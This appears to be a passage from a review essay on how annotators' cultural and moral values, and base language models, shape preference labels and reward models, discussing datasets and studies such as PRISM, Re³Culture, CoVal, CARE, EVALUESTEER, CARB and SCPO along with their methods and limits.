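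Even a perfect count of annotators' reasons would depend on which responses they saw. PRISM's 21 models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker systems, so many pairs probably differed obviously in quality. Values might decide far more of the choices if both answers were good and gave the same facts. The comments still show that labels from value-laden conversations reflect more than annotators' views on a moral question.

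### Asking for the values directly

Because preference labels mix many reasons, Yao and colleagues asked people to state their values. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each country. Each participant picked a question from a prepared pool and kept it only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance to their culture, cultural distinctiveness and plausibility. They then ranked the values relevant to the question, wrote an answer guided by that ranking and listed answers they considered inappropriate.

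Participants did this once for themselves and once according to what they believed their community expected. The two sets of values were similar but not the same. The dataset contains values and answers for more than 6,000 questions, along with over 20,000 short principles about what people should do or avoid, such as when caring for parents.

Some participants reached the same answer from different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China agreed that society should hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean most wanted people to share only accurate, verified information. The Chinese participant put public safety and social order first, followed by holding large platforms accountable for the harm they cause.

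Differences like this also occur within a country. Two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours shouldn't pressure anyone to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One's top value was informing people with facts, followed by using resources responsibly, while the other's was people's freedom to choose. Yao and colleagues found these pairs by searching for similar answers with different values, and call the published cases illustrative, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is.

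Annotators like these would probably give the same preference labels, so the labels wouldn't show the difference in their values. This might not matter for the original question, since both would be happy with the same response, but it could matter when a reward model applies what it has learned to a new one. For example, the participant who prioritised accuracy and the one who prioritised public order could easily disagree about whether a newspaper should publish an accurate report that might start a riot.

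Yao and colleagues tested whether participants' ranked values matched their written answers. A language model judged 95.3 per cent of the answers consistent with the participant's values. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, the figure fell to 84.5 per cent. The order of the values therefore carries some information.

But that order is hard to infer from the answers. Even with the original ranking, the judge found a clear match to the order in only 34.9 per cent of cases. In about 60 per cent, the answer fitted the values but didn't show which came first. Participants had also just ranked the values and knew that their answer should follow them, so some consistency was to be expected. The result shows that people can write an answer to fit stated priorities, but it doesn't show that those priorities would guide their choices between chatbot responses.

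Standard questionnaires were a poor substitute for asking about a particular situation. Yao and colleagues used participants' answers to a Schwartz questionnaire to predict which of two values each person would rank higher when answering a question. The predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A language model converted participants' chosen values into the ten Schwartz values, so conversion errors may partly explain the weak result.

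Priorities also changed with the topic. On average across the four cultures, conformity received more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal life choices, self-direction received about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 against 0.115). Even an accurate survey showing that one country values conformity more than another may therefore be little help in predicting how its annotators would label advice about changing careers.

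### Differences between cultures and within them

Yao and colleagues used the questionnaires to compare differences between cultures with those between age groups, genders, regions and ethnic groups within one culture. Answers were on a six-point scale, and the researchers subtracted each person's average from their scores so that people who agree with everything wouldn't distort the comparison. For each pair of groups, they took the absolute difference in average score on each of the ten Schwartz values, then averaged those ten differences. The average difference was 0.354 between cultures and 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture.

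These figures support the claim that differences within a culture approach those between cultures, but they don't show that the two are equally large, because smaller groups differ more by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, two groups of 30 people with identical true averages would differ by about 0.21 points on a typical value, while two groups of 175 would differ by about 0.08. Splitting the Chinese sample into five regions could easily produce groups of about 30, so sampling error may have raised the figure for demographic groups more than the figure for cultures.

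Chance probably doesn't explain all the differences within cultures. Random subsets of participants, some containing only a fifth of the sample, were closer to their culture's overall profile than demographic subgroups were. A developer who recruited only young people in Seoul would therefore probably misjudge South Korean values, though it is uncertain by how much.

The open-ended answers are harder to compare across cultures. Yao and colleagues used language models to select questions on which simulated cultures gave different answers, and participants then kept those they considered distinctive. This is a sensible way to find cultural differences, but not to estimate how common they are in ordinary chatbot use. People from different cultures also often chose different questions. Singaporeans, for example, chose questions on religion about two percentage points more often than the four-culture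 average.

Language models role-playing people from these cultures could not replace real participants. Their simulated values varied less across demographic groups than people's did, and were usually closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants personally believed. The simulated values also matched those of adults under 45 better than those of older adults. A developer who replaced human annotators with simulated ones could lose much of the disagreement that a multi-country dataset is supposed to record.

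### CoVal's written criteria

OpenAI has tried a different way to find out why people prefer some responses to others. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 invented prompts on contested subjects, taken from an earlier OpenAI study of public views on the company's rules for model behaviour. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses that a language model had written to represent different viewpoints.

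Participants then rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, with an average of 16.7 participants per prompt.

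One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage between one man and several women) in rural Senegal. Some criteria required a purely factual response without moral or religious commentary. Others required the response to include Islamic context or to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. No response could satisfy all these criteria, but they show what the disagreement is about more clearly than a ranking of four responses would.

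Many of the other criteria are more about quality than morality. For a question about universal basic income, participants wanted statistics, historical examples and arguments on both sides. A more obviously moral criterion was that the response shouldn't hint that poorer people are lazy. Using CoVal to separate values from other reasons therefore requires someone to go through the criteria and decide which ones express values.

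Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria into a score for any response $y$:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k\in K(y)}\bar r_k\,n_k^{1/4}$$

Here $K(y)$ is the set of criteria that apply to the response, $\bar r_k$ is the average signed rating of criterion $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it. $M$ is the highest total that any response could achieve. A criterion with an average rating of 6 from 16 people contributes 12 before division by $M$, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion rated only by the participant who wrote it, with a rating of 10, contributes 10.

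Participants didn't see each other's criteria, so each person rated only their own. One person who cares strongly about a criterion can therefore count for almost as much as 16 people who care moderately. The average also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 8 and another eight rate it −8, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion that nobody cares about. A pooled reward model also treats a bitter moral dispute the same as general indifference.

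Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. A response's score is the share of these criteria that it meets. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. It excludes conflicting criteria by design, so it is less suitable than the full set for studying disagreement.

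### How well the criteria predict choices

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study, and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring response in slightly over 60 per cent of comparisons. This was true for returning participants and newcomers, and for both versions of the criteria.

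The scores agreed better with the crowd's overall ranking, matching the order of about 75 per cent of pairs with the full criteria and 76 per cent with the short version. This is possible because a crowd can have a clear preference even when its members disagree. If 60 per cent of people preferred the higher-scoring response in every pair, the scores would match the crowd every time but mispredict 40 per cent of individual choices. High agreement with a crowd is therefore weak evidence that a score represents the people in it.

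The new responses also made the test of values easier. For each prompt, participants ranked the most popular original response, a version that a model had rewritten to meet some of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. All three came from one starting point, so they probably differed less in moral stance than the original four did. On the original four, the scores matched the crowd's order for only 61 per cent of pairs with the full criteria and 58 per cent with the short version, even though the same participants had supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing results from the two sets directly, since the sets also had different ranges of scores.

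The participants came from many countries, but Hitzig and colleagues report no results by country. Similar accuracy among returning participants and newcomers suggests that the criteria are useful beyond the people who wrote them, but it doesn't show whether Indians and Americans, for instance, want different things from a response about polygyny.

That would be hard to establish prompt by prompt, because the average prompt has only 16.7 participants spread over 19 countries, or fewer than one per country. Researchers could still group similar criteria across prompts, such as every request for religious context, and compare countries' average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting subgroup results when opinions are split, and have released the full set of ratings for others to analyse.

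### Agreement about customs

People from one culture can agree strongly about which chatbot responses suit it. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to rate the appropriateness of nine language models' responses to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. The dataset has about 31,700 responses to 3,490 questions, which cover culture-specific things such as foods and places, opinions about them, social norms, everyday knowledge and language.

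A second group of native speakers rated the responses to 75 questions for each culture. Guo and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arab and 0.92 for Japanese culture. On most of these questions, knowledge of the culture is probably enough to recognise a bad response. For example, a Japanese annotator who marks down a wrong explanation of a proverb is correcting a mistake that another Japanese annotator will probably notice too.

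Only two Arab annotators gave the original ratings and one more provided the comparison, so the agreement can't represent the range of opinion across the Arab world. The responses also varied widely in quality, and annotators can agree about such differences without sharing many values. In a separate test on questions about Arab culture, one of the nine models averaged 5.33 out of 10 and another 2.11. Opinion questions made up only a fifth of the 75, so high overall agreement could hide more disagreement on them.

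In a 2026 study of cultural appropriateness in Arabic, the 50 most disputed items drew both the lowest and the highest ratings. Because these items were chosen for being disputed, they don't indicate how often Arabic speakers disagree, but they do show that people who share a language can judge appropriateness very differently.

The contrast with CARE matters when developers use agreement to check label quality. Low agreement about the meaning of a proverb suggests that some annotators are careless or poorly informed. On a moral question, the disagreement may be what a researcher wants to study, as with the divisive pairs that WritingPreferenceBench tends to leave out.

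### Moral concerns and offensive language

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) links moral values to differences between countries in how offensive people find language. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 people in 21 countries about how offensive they found various texts. They separately measured participants' moral concerns, including care (protecting people from harm) and purity (avoiding what seems degrading or unclean).

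Davani and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is associated with another measured variable. Suppose people in one country rate a comment one point more offensive than people in another, and score half a point higher on concern about purity. If each extra point of purity concern goes with a 0.8-point higher offensiveness rating among people in the same country, purity concern accounts for 0.4 points of the gap. They found that concerns about care and purity mediated differences between countries, and that individuals' own moral concerns mattered more than those typical of their country.

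This is more direct evidence than PRISM's comments that labels carry value differences, because the analysis doesn't depend on people explaining their choices. But it is still correlational. Religious upbringing, for example, might both strengthen concern about purity and change which words a person finds offensive, without the concern causing the judgement. People may also judge a comment differently because they hold different beliefs about what the writer meant or whom the words might harm. And judging whether a comment is offensive isn't the same as choosing between two chatbot responses, where people may prefer a polite, well-informed answer despite its moral stance.

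Applying the same method to preference labels would require separate measurements of annotators' moral concerns. PRISM has the labels and each participant's own description of their values, but no standard moral questionnaire. Re³Culture has questionnaires and written answers, but its participants didn't choose between responses. If researchers collected preference labels and moral questionnaires from the same people, they could test how much of a difference between countries' labels disappears when they compare annotators with similar moral concerns.

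## Tests of what trained reward models favour

A reward model's leaning may come from its annotators' labels or from its base language model. To find out which, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same.

### Training on true and false statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on labels that record only whether an answer is true. In every training pair, they marked the true answer as chosen and the false one as rejected. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with publicly documented training text, and trained each size separately on four datasets. TruthfulQA has questions designed to draw false answers from language models, FEVER has claims about Wikipedia subjects such as people and places, and SciQ has science questions. The fourth dataset contains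 4,000 simple true and false statements that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study.

The researchers then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 had written, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that a woman should have the right to choose an abortion, and the right-leaning one is that abortion should be illegal. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

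Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the reward models' political leaning. The models could have learned it from political material in the training data, but the researchers used keyword searches and manual checks and found such material in only about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets. They removed it before training. False statements and right-leaning ones might also share wording patterns, such as more frequent use of "not". To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar leaning on the GPT-4 and Gemini statements, so wording may explain that result, but on the other three datasets its scores were not clearly related to the reward models' scores.

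Another possibility is that the political statements differ in accuracy, since the pairs are matched on topic but not on facts. For example, the left-leaning statement that police reform is necessary to address systemic racism can be true only if systemic racism exists. A reward model that has learned to recognise true statements might score a political statement higher because its factual premise is better supported.

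The results by topic don't fit this explanation very well. The table shows how much higher right-leaning statements scored than left-leaning ones, so a negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. Each figure is the sum of the overall effect of political leaning in the published regression and the adjustment for that topic. The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order of topics can be compared between them.

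| Topic | Trained on true and false statements | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |

Among the models trained on true and false statements, the leftward leaning was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change. Much of the dispute about unions is over values, whereas the scientific evidence on climate change favours one side's premises, so one would expect the leaning to be especially large on climate change if accuracy explained it. On the death penalty, the models leaned right.

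The political leaning could also come from the language model. All 12 combinations start from Pythia, so they are not independent tests, and Pythia may have associated left-leaning statements with reliable writing before the reward training began. A useful control would be to train the same models on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that false answers earn the higher score. If the political leaning also reversed, the training on truth would be the cause, whereas if it stayed the same, the cause would be Pythia.

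Fulay and colleagues also tested three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences, and all three leaned left. But a left-leaning reward model is weak evidence about its annotators' politics, because reward models can acquire a similar leaning from labels about science and Wikipedia.

The truthfulness experiment doesn't seem to have a published replication, although many studies have tested the politics of finished chatbots. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that most leading models lean left on highly polarised topics, some only mildly, and that some take right-leaning positions on particular topics. These tests can't show which stage of training caused the lean. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of politics is Western and especially American. A reward model that favours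 labour unions and gun control is on the American left, but those positions may not go together in Indian or Brazilian politics.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Political statements combine facts, values and style. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used much shorter responses. They had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a word, part of a word or an emoji. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens to score, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

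An exhaustive search like this shows which answers score highest and lowest without sampling responses or deciding in advance which values to look for. One developer had built two of the reward models with the same preference data, but the one based on Gemma scored variations of "love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored variations of "freedom" highest. Across all ten models, the choice of base language model accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in how much their rankings differed.

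Preference labels can give a reward model a leaning that doesn't reflect anyone's values. Christian and colleagues found that some words for groups of people, including Black people and Jews, scored very low, in some cases alongside words for killers. They suggest that training for harmlessness may be the cause. Annotators presumably reject hateful responses, many of which mention these groups, and a reward model could learn to penalise the mention instead of the hatred.

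### What Llama and Gemma bring with them

In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two broad groups. The groups were agency words about individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words about ties with other people, such as "friends" and "relationships". The researchers scored 263 of these words with the same ten reward models, using 54 versions of the prompt, half of which asked for the greatest thing ever and half for the worst.

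When the question was what the greatest thing is, Llama-based reward models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. Both differences reversed when the question was what the worst thing is. A reward model that simply gave familiar words high scores would not show this reversal, because it would rank those words highly for both questions. A second word list covered moral concerns, including authority, loyalty and purity. For these three, the difference between Llama and Gemma went in the same direction for both questions, so it is harder to interpret as a difference in values.

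The contrast is also relative, because both groups had more words of communion than of agency among their ten highest-scoring words. The Llama group averaged 3.67 words of communion and 2.33 of agency, while the Gemma group averaged 5 and 0.

To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues examined Llama and Gemma before any reward training. They calculated the probability each language model assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers, and again Llama ranked words of agency higher and Gemma ranked words of communion higher. The pattern appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

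The researchers then compared the two language models by running the mathematics of RLHF backwards. For any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. The formula gives the reward model that would have been needed to train Llama from Gemma, although nobody did this. The ratio can be very large for meaningless tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This leaves only differences that would show up in actual answers.

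By this measure, the token that most distinguished Llama from a small Gemma model was "Freedom". "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the calculation for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all of them.

### How much preference data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data, Bradley–Terry loss and settings for both. Any difference between the two reward models must therefore come from the models they started from.

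One pair of reward models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, was trained on about 77,000 preferences. The gap between them in agency and communion was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The labels thus had an effect of their own, moving the two models towards each other, but did not erase the starting difference. The Gemma model came to score words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to score "marriages" and "families" higher and "decision" lower.

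In other runs, the researchers used between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a different dataset. The source of the preferences made little difference, but the quantity mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to shrink the gap between Llama and Gemma substantially. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, leaned even more towards communion than those built on Gemma, and even 100,000 preferences did not close the gap between the Qwen models and those built on Llama or Gemma. Two reward models from another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, perhaps because that developer's training method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

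Cultural preference datasets are often smaller than this. Community Alignment, for example, would have only about 47,000 comparisons per country if its five countries had contributed equally. If a developer built an Indian reward model on Llama and an American one on Gemma, a difference between the language models could easily be mistaken for a difference between India and the United States. However, these experiments used general preference data, not labels chosen to teach agency or communion. Labels that directly concern a value might change a reward model's leaning with far fewer examples.

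One-word answers are also very different from moral advice. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" as the greatest thing ever might still favour a response that tells someone to look after an ageing parent. Christian and colleagues point out that their earlier study found similar patterns in longer sequences, but those were strings of tokens that an optimisation method had found, not ordinary chatbot responses.

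### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven publicly available reward models with groups of people. She used 493 questions from American opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center and had each reward model score every answer option. To make the scores comparable with survey results, she converted them into shares that add up to one:

$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_c e^{r(q,c)}}$$

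Here $q$ is a question, $\omega$ is one of its answers, and the sum runs over all the answers. Elle measured how close these shares were to the answers of 60 demographic groups. She also compared the reward models with participants in PRISM.

Overall closeness depended mainly on the reward model. For PRISM participants as a whole, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But the ranking of groups by closeness was largely similar across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The best matches were Americans from the South with less formal education.

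That seems hard to reconcile with the left-leaning scores that Fulay and colleagues found. Converting the reward models' scores into shares may be part of the reason. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, the formula gives them almost equal shares, which resemble the responses of a divided or unsure group. Elle found that groups with more extreme political ideologies matched the reward models less well, as one would expect if this were happening. The ranking may therefore partly measure disagreement within each group, not just which opinions the reward models favour.

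Even if the ranking reflects opinions, an audit like this can't show where those opinions came from. The seven reward models differ in their language models, preference data and training methods. Where they agree, the cause might be similar annotators, similar internet text or the wording of the questions.

### Values and style in EVALUESTEER

EVALUESTEER gives more control over the responses. Ghate and colleagues combined 18 sets of values, drawn from World Values Survey respondents, with 16 sets of style preferences to create 288 simulated users. They paired each user with 24 conversations in four style variants and six kinds of comparison, making 165,888 preference pairs. For each pair, a reward model had to pick the response that the simulated user would prefer. Four of the six models tested were general language models instructed to act as judges. Only two, both developed by Skywork,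 were conventional reward models.

Without any information about the user, all six models favoured responses that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. The models differed more on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Most also favoured long, formal, hard-to-read responses.

GPT-4o wrote all the responses, which may have contributed to the secular leaning. Zhang and colleagues found that almost every language model they tested gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers in English by default. GPT-4o may write better secular responses than religious ones, so the reward models could have been favouring quality. Human checkers approved 98.6 per cent of a sample from the dataset, which shows that the responses expressed the intended values and styles, but not that both sides were equally persuasive.

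Ghate and colleagues then tested whether they could steer each model by giving it a description of the user. The full description, which contained about 200 statements of the user's values and four of their style preferences, raised the best model's accuracy from 42 to about 75 per cent. When the description included only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy was above 99 per cent. This figure is high partly because the benchmark kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly with the relevant statements. Still, the gap of about 25 points shows that models that can apply a stated value often fail to find it among 200 others. Elle, however, found no evidence that a prompt describing a group could steer reward models away from their existing biases.

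In some comparisons, one response matched the user's values in a style the user disliked, and the other had the right style but the wrong values. When the instructions didn't say which mattered more, the models chose the response with the right style more often, by an average of 32.8 percentage points. That is about 66 per cent against 34 if every choice counted as one or the other. For one of the Skywork reward models, the gap was 46.6 points. The difference remained when the researchers gave the models four statements about values and four about style, so the length of the value descriptions wasn't the cause.

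These results show that a group-conditioned reward model could respond to a description of a culture mainly by favouring a different tone. An Indian user, for example, might receive more formal answers with the same secular content. The results don't show that the models chose wrongly, because a simulated user has no actual preference between a warm response that offends her beliefs and a cold one that respects them.

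Steering also differs from training because describing the user changes a model's scores without changing any labels. A model that can be steered may therefore have learned about cultural differences entirely from books and websites rather than from annotators.

### Cultural knowledge and surface features

A reward model can also identify what a culture considers appropriate without favouring that culture's values. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each represented by one language. The prompts concern everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and expressions such as idioms. For each prompt, a reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

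The best model, a large Qwen model acting as a judge, averaged 76.5 per cent accuracy, and the best conventional reward model averaged 73 per cent. The models did well on safety and worst on values, where their accuracy also varied most between cultures.

The good and rejected responses in CARB differ in factual accuracy. The researchers had leading language models write the good responses using accurate reference material about a culture, and the rejected ones using deliberately mismatched material. Human annotators then confirmed that the rejected responses contained inaccuracies. WritingPreferenceBench, by contrast, filtered out errors to test what else reward models could detect. CARB's value questions come from the World Values Survey, so choosing the better response seems to require knowing what people in a country think. That knowledge is useful to a chatbot, but testing for it reveals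 little about which values a reward model would favour between two accurate responses.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also examined what the scores depend on. They took 100 responses each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered them in four ways. One alteration changed the central cultural concept, which made the response wrong. The other three removed the name of the culture, translated the response into another language or rephrased it, all without changing its meaning. A good reward model's score should change a lot after the first alteration and little after the others.

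The best conventional reward model and the best two language models acting as judges reacted more to the change in content than to the superficial changes. The other seven models did the reverse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that most reward models rely on surface features. This is true of the ten they tested, but the pattern depends heavily on how capable the model is. All the altered responses concerned everyday cultural knowledge. Nobody made equivalent changes to a response about a moral question, such as reversing its position on divorce while keeping its wording as close as possible.

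Reward models' sensitivity to translation is especially worrying in research on preference labels. If a model scores the same advice lower in Arabic than in English, Arabic speakers' and English speakers' labels will seem to have trained it to favour different things, even if both groups agreed.

### Think-as-Locals

As a remedy, the researchers developed Think-as-Locals, a way of training language models that act as judges. Before choosing between two responses, the model has to write down the criteria that someone from the culture would apply. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for an incorrect one, plus a reward for useful criteria:

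$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \log p(j \mid \text{responses, criteria}) - \log p(j \mid \text{responses})$$

Here $j$ is the correct verdict, and the calculation averages over its tokens. The reward is positive if writing the criteria makes the model more likely to reach the correct verdict.

The table shows results on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB and of M-RewardBench, a translated test of general quality. RM-R1 is an earlier method for training reward models that reason before judging, and the researchers retrained it on their own data for comparison.

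| Model | M-RewardBench (%) | CARB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 77.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RM-R1 on the new data | 79.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Think-as-Locals | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no further training | 86.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Think-as-Locals | 89.5 | 84.3 |

Think-as-Locals raised the smaller model's accuracy on CARB by 16.2 points. RM-R1 raised it by 12.9 points with the same data, so most of the improvement probably comes from the data and from reasoning in general, and about three points from the criteria. The criteria also helped Think-as-Locals models depend less on superficial features and more on cultural content when the researchers repeated their alterations.

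The method needs a correct verdict for every training pair. That is reasonable for the meaning of an idiom, but when Egyptians disagree about divorce, someone has to decide whose view counts as correct before training can begin. Using the majority's answer would teach the model to write criteria that reflect the majority's view and present them as the local view.

### Same language model, different annotators

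Most of these tests can't show that labels caused a reward model's leaning. Audits of finished reward models compare models that differ in many ways at once. Comparing Llama with Gemma varies only the language model, so it doesn't test the effect of labels. To isolate that effect, researchers have to train copies of the same language model on labels from different groups of annotators.

Suppose a reward model built from a language model initially scores the secular response to the grieving user 0.6 higher than the faith response. Training one copy on labels from devout annotators lowers this lead to 0.2, and training another on labels from secular annotators raises it to 1.0. Both copies still favour the secular response, so an auditor of either would find a secular leaning and might attribute it to the annotators, even though the devout annotators' labels reduced that leaning. The effect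 of the labels is visible only in the difference of 0.8 between the two copies.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people from the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. They then used direct preference optimisation to train copies of each of seven language models on ratings from different groups, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings.

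Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and copies trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 points more than training on men's. Each comparison starts from the same language models, so these results can't come from differences between base models such as Llama and Gemma.

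These differences may not come from values either. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, so their ratings would have marked fewer responses as needing improvement. A group that uses the top of the scale more often could produce a different chatbot even if it ranked the responses in the same order as everyone else. Each participant also rated only five of the 1,761 responses, so the groups didn't all judge the same ones. Members of each group agreed only modestly, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

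Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority rating, so two developers could get noticeably different chatbots from the same annotators if they processed the ratings differently.

The study is more informative about demographic groups than about cultures, since it did not train separate German and American versions for these comparisons and used no reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) comes closer on both counts. It starts with two different reward models and further trains separate copies of each on PRISM labels from one country at a time (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada), so readers can check whether a country's labels have the same effect on both.

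With this design, a difference between the Chilean and Canadian reward models can be attributed to the two countries' data but not specifically to values, because PRISM's participants chose their own topics and rated different chatbots.

A stricter version would have equal numbers of annotators from every country label the same fact-matched pairs, then train copies of several language models on each country's labels. Researchers would also train copies on labels from randomly mixed groups of annotators. If the reward models for the random groups differed as much as those for the countries, the national differences would be no larger than chance would produce. This experiment might need fewer than 100,000 labels per country, because copies of the same language model share its original leaning, which largely cancels out when they are compared. The labels only have to produce a difference larger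 than the one between random groups, whereas a developer who wants to remove the leaning needs enough labels to outweigh it.

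## Methods for recovering group values from comparisons

When a developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, they can train a separate copy of a reward model on each group's labels. But small groups provide few labels, and many of those reflect tastes that nearly everyone shares, such as a preference for clear answers. Some methods therefore try to identify the labels that distinguish a group from others. Other methods look for unrecorded groups, or express group differences as weights on named values or as written principles. Researchers usually test these methods by predicting new labels or by using simulated people whose values they chose, but neither test establishes whether a method recovers what real people value.

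### Reward models for known groups

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* uses a method called SCPO to build country-specific reward models. SCPO compares each country's labels with a "global" reward model, trained on general preference data, that stands in for mainstream preferences. Suppose a Chilean annotator preferred one response to another. The global reward model's scores for the two responses imply a probability that the chosen one is better, and a filtering step discards the pair if that probability reaches a threshold. A threshold of one half keeps only the pairs on which the global reward model disagrees with the annotator, which was about half of the data for one reward model and a third for the other.

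A weighting step then multiplies each remaining pair's contribution to the training loss by

$$W = \min\Big(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_c)-r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_r))/T},\; 1\Big)$$

where $r_{\text{glo}}$ is the global score and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. Suppose $T$ is 1 and the global reward model gives the secular response to the grieving user a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the Chilean annotator chose the faith response, her label gets a weight of 40/60, or about 0.67. If the global reward model gives the secular response a 95 per cent chance, the weight is only about 0.05.

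SCPO is based on the premise that a small disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be a mistake or an outlier. That seems reasonable for questions about travel or recipes. But on a contested moral question, a real difference between cultures may well be large, and SCPO would then learn least from the labels that depart furthest from the mainstream.

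The table shows results for a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, averaged over the seven countries. Each figure is the share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with PRISM participants whose labels it had not seen. The last column covers only the pairs on which those participants disagreed with the global reward model.

| Training | All pairs (%) | Pairs that contradict the global reward model (%) |
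|---|---|---|
| None (global reward model) | 58.6 | 0, by definition |
| All of a country's labels | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Filtering only | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Weighting only | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4 | 28.7 |

Filtering alone made the reward model worse than guessing on the full set, probably because every remaining label contradicts the model's starting scores. The easiest way to fit those labels is to reverse the scores, even where the country's annotators agree with them.

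The tuned version did best overall, but it still matched the global reward model on more than 70 per cent of the pairs where the country's participants disagreed with it. Most of its accuracy therefore comes from preferences that the country shares with the mainstream. The researchers don't aim for a high score in the last column, because it may mean that the reward model has become lopsided. They also caution against treating these pairs, which are a convenient way to measure disagreement, as a culture's authentic values.

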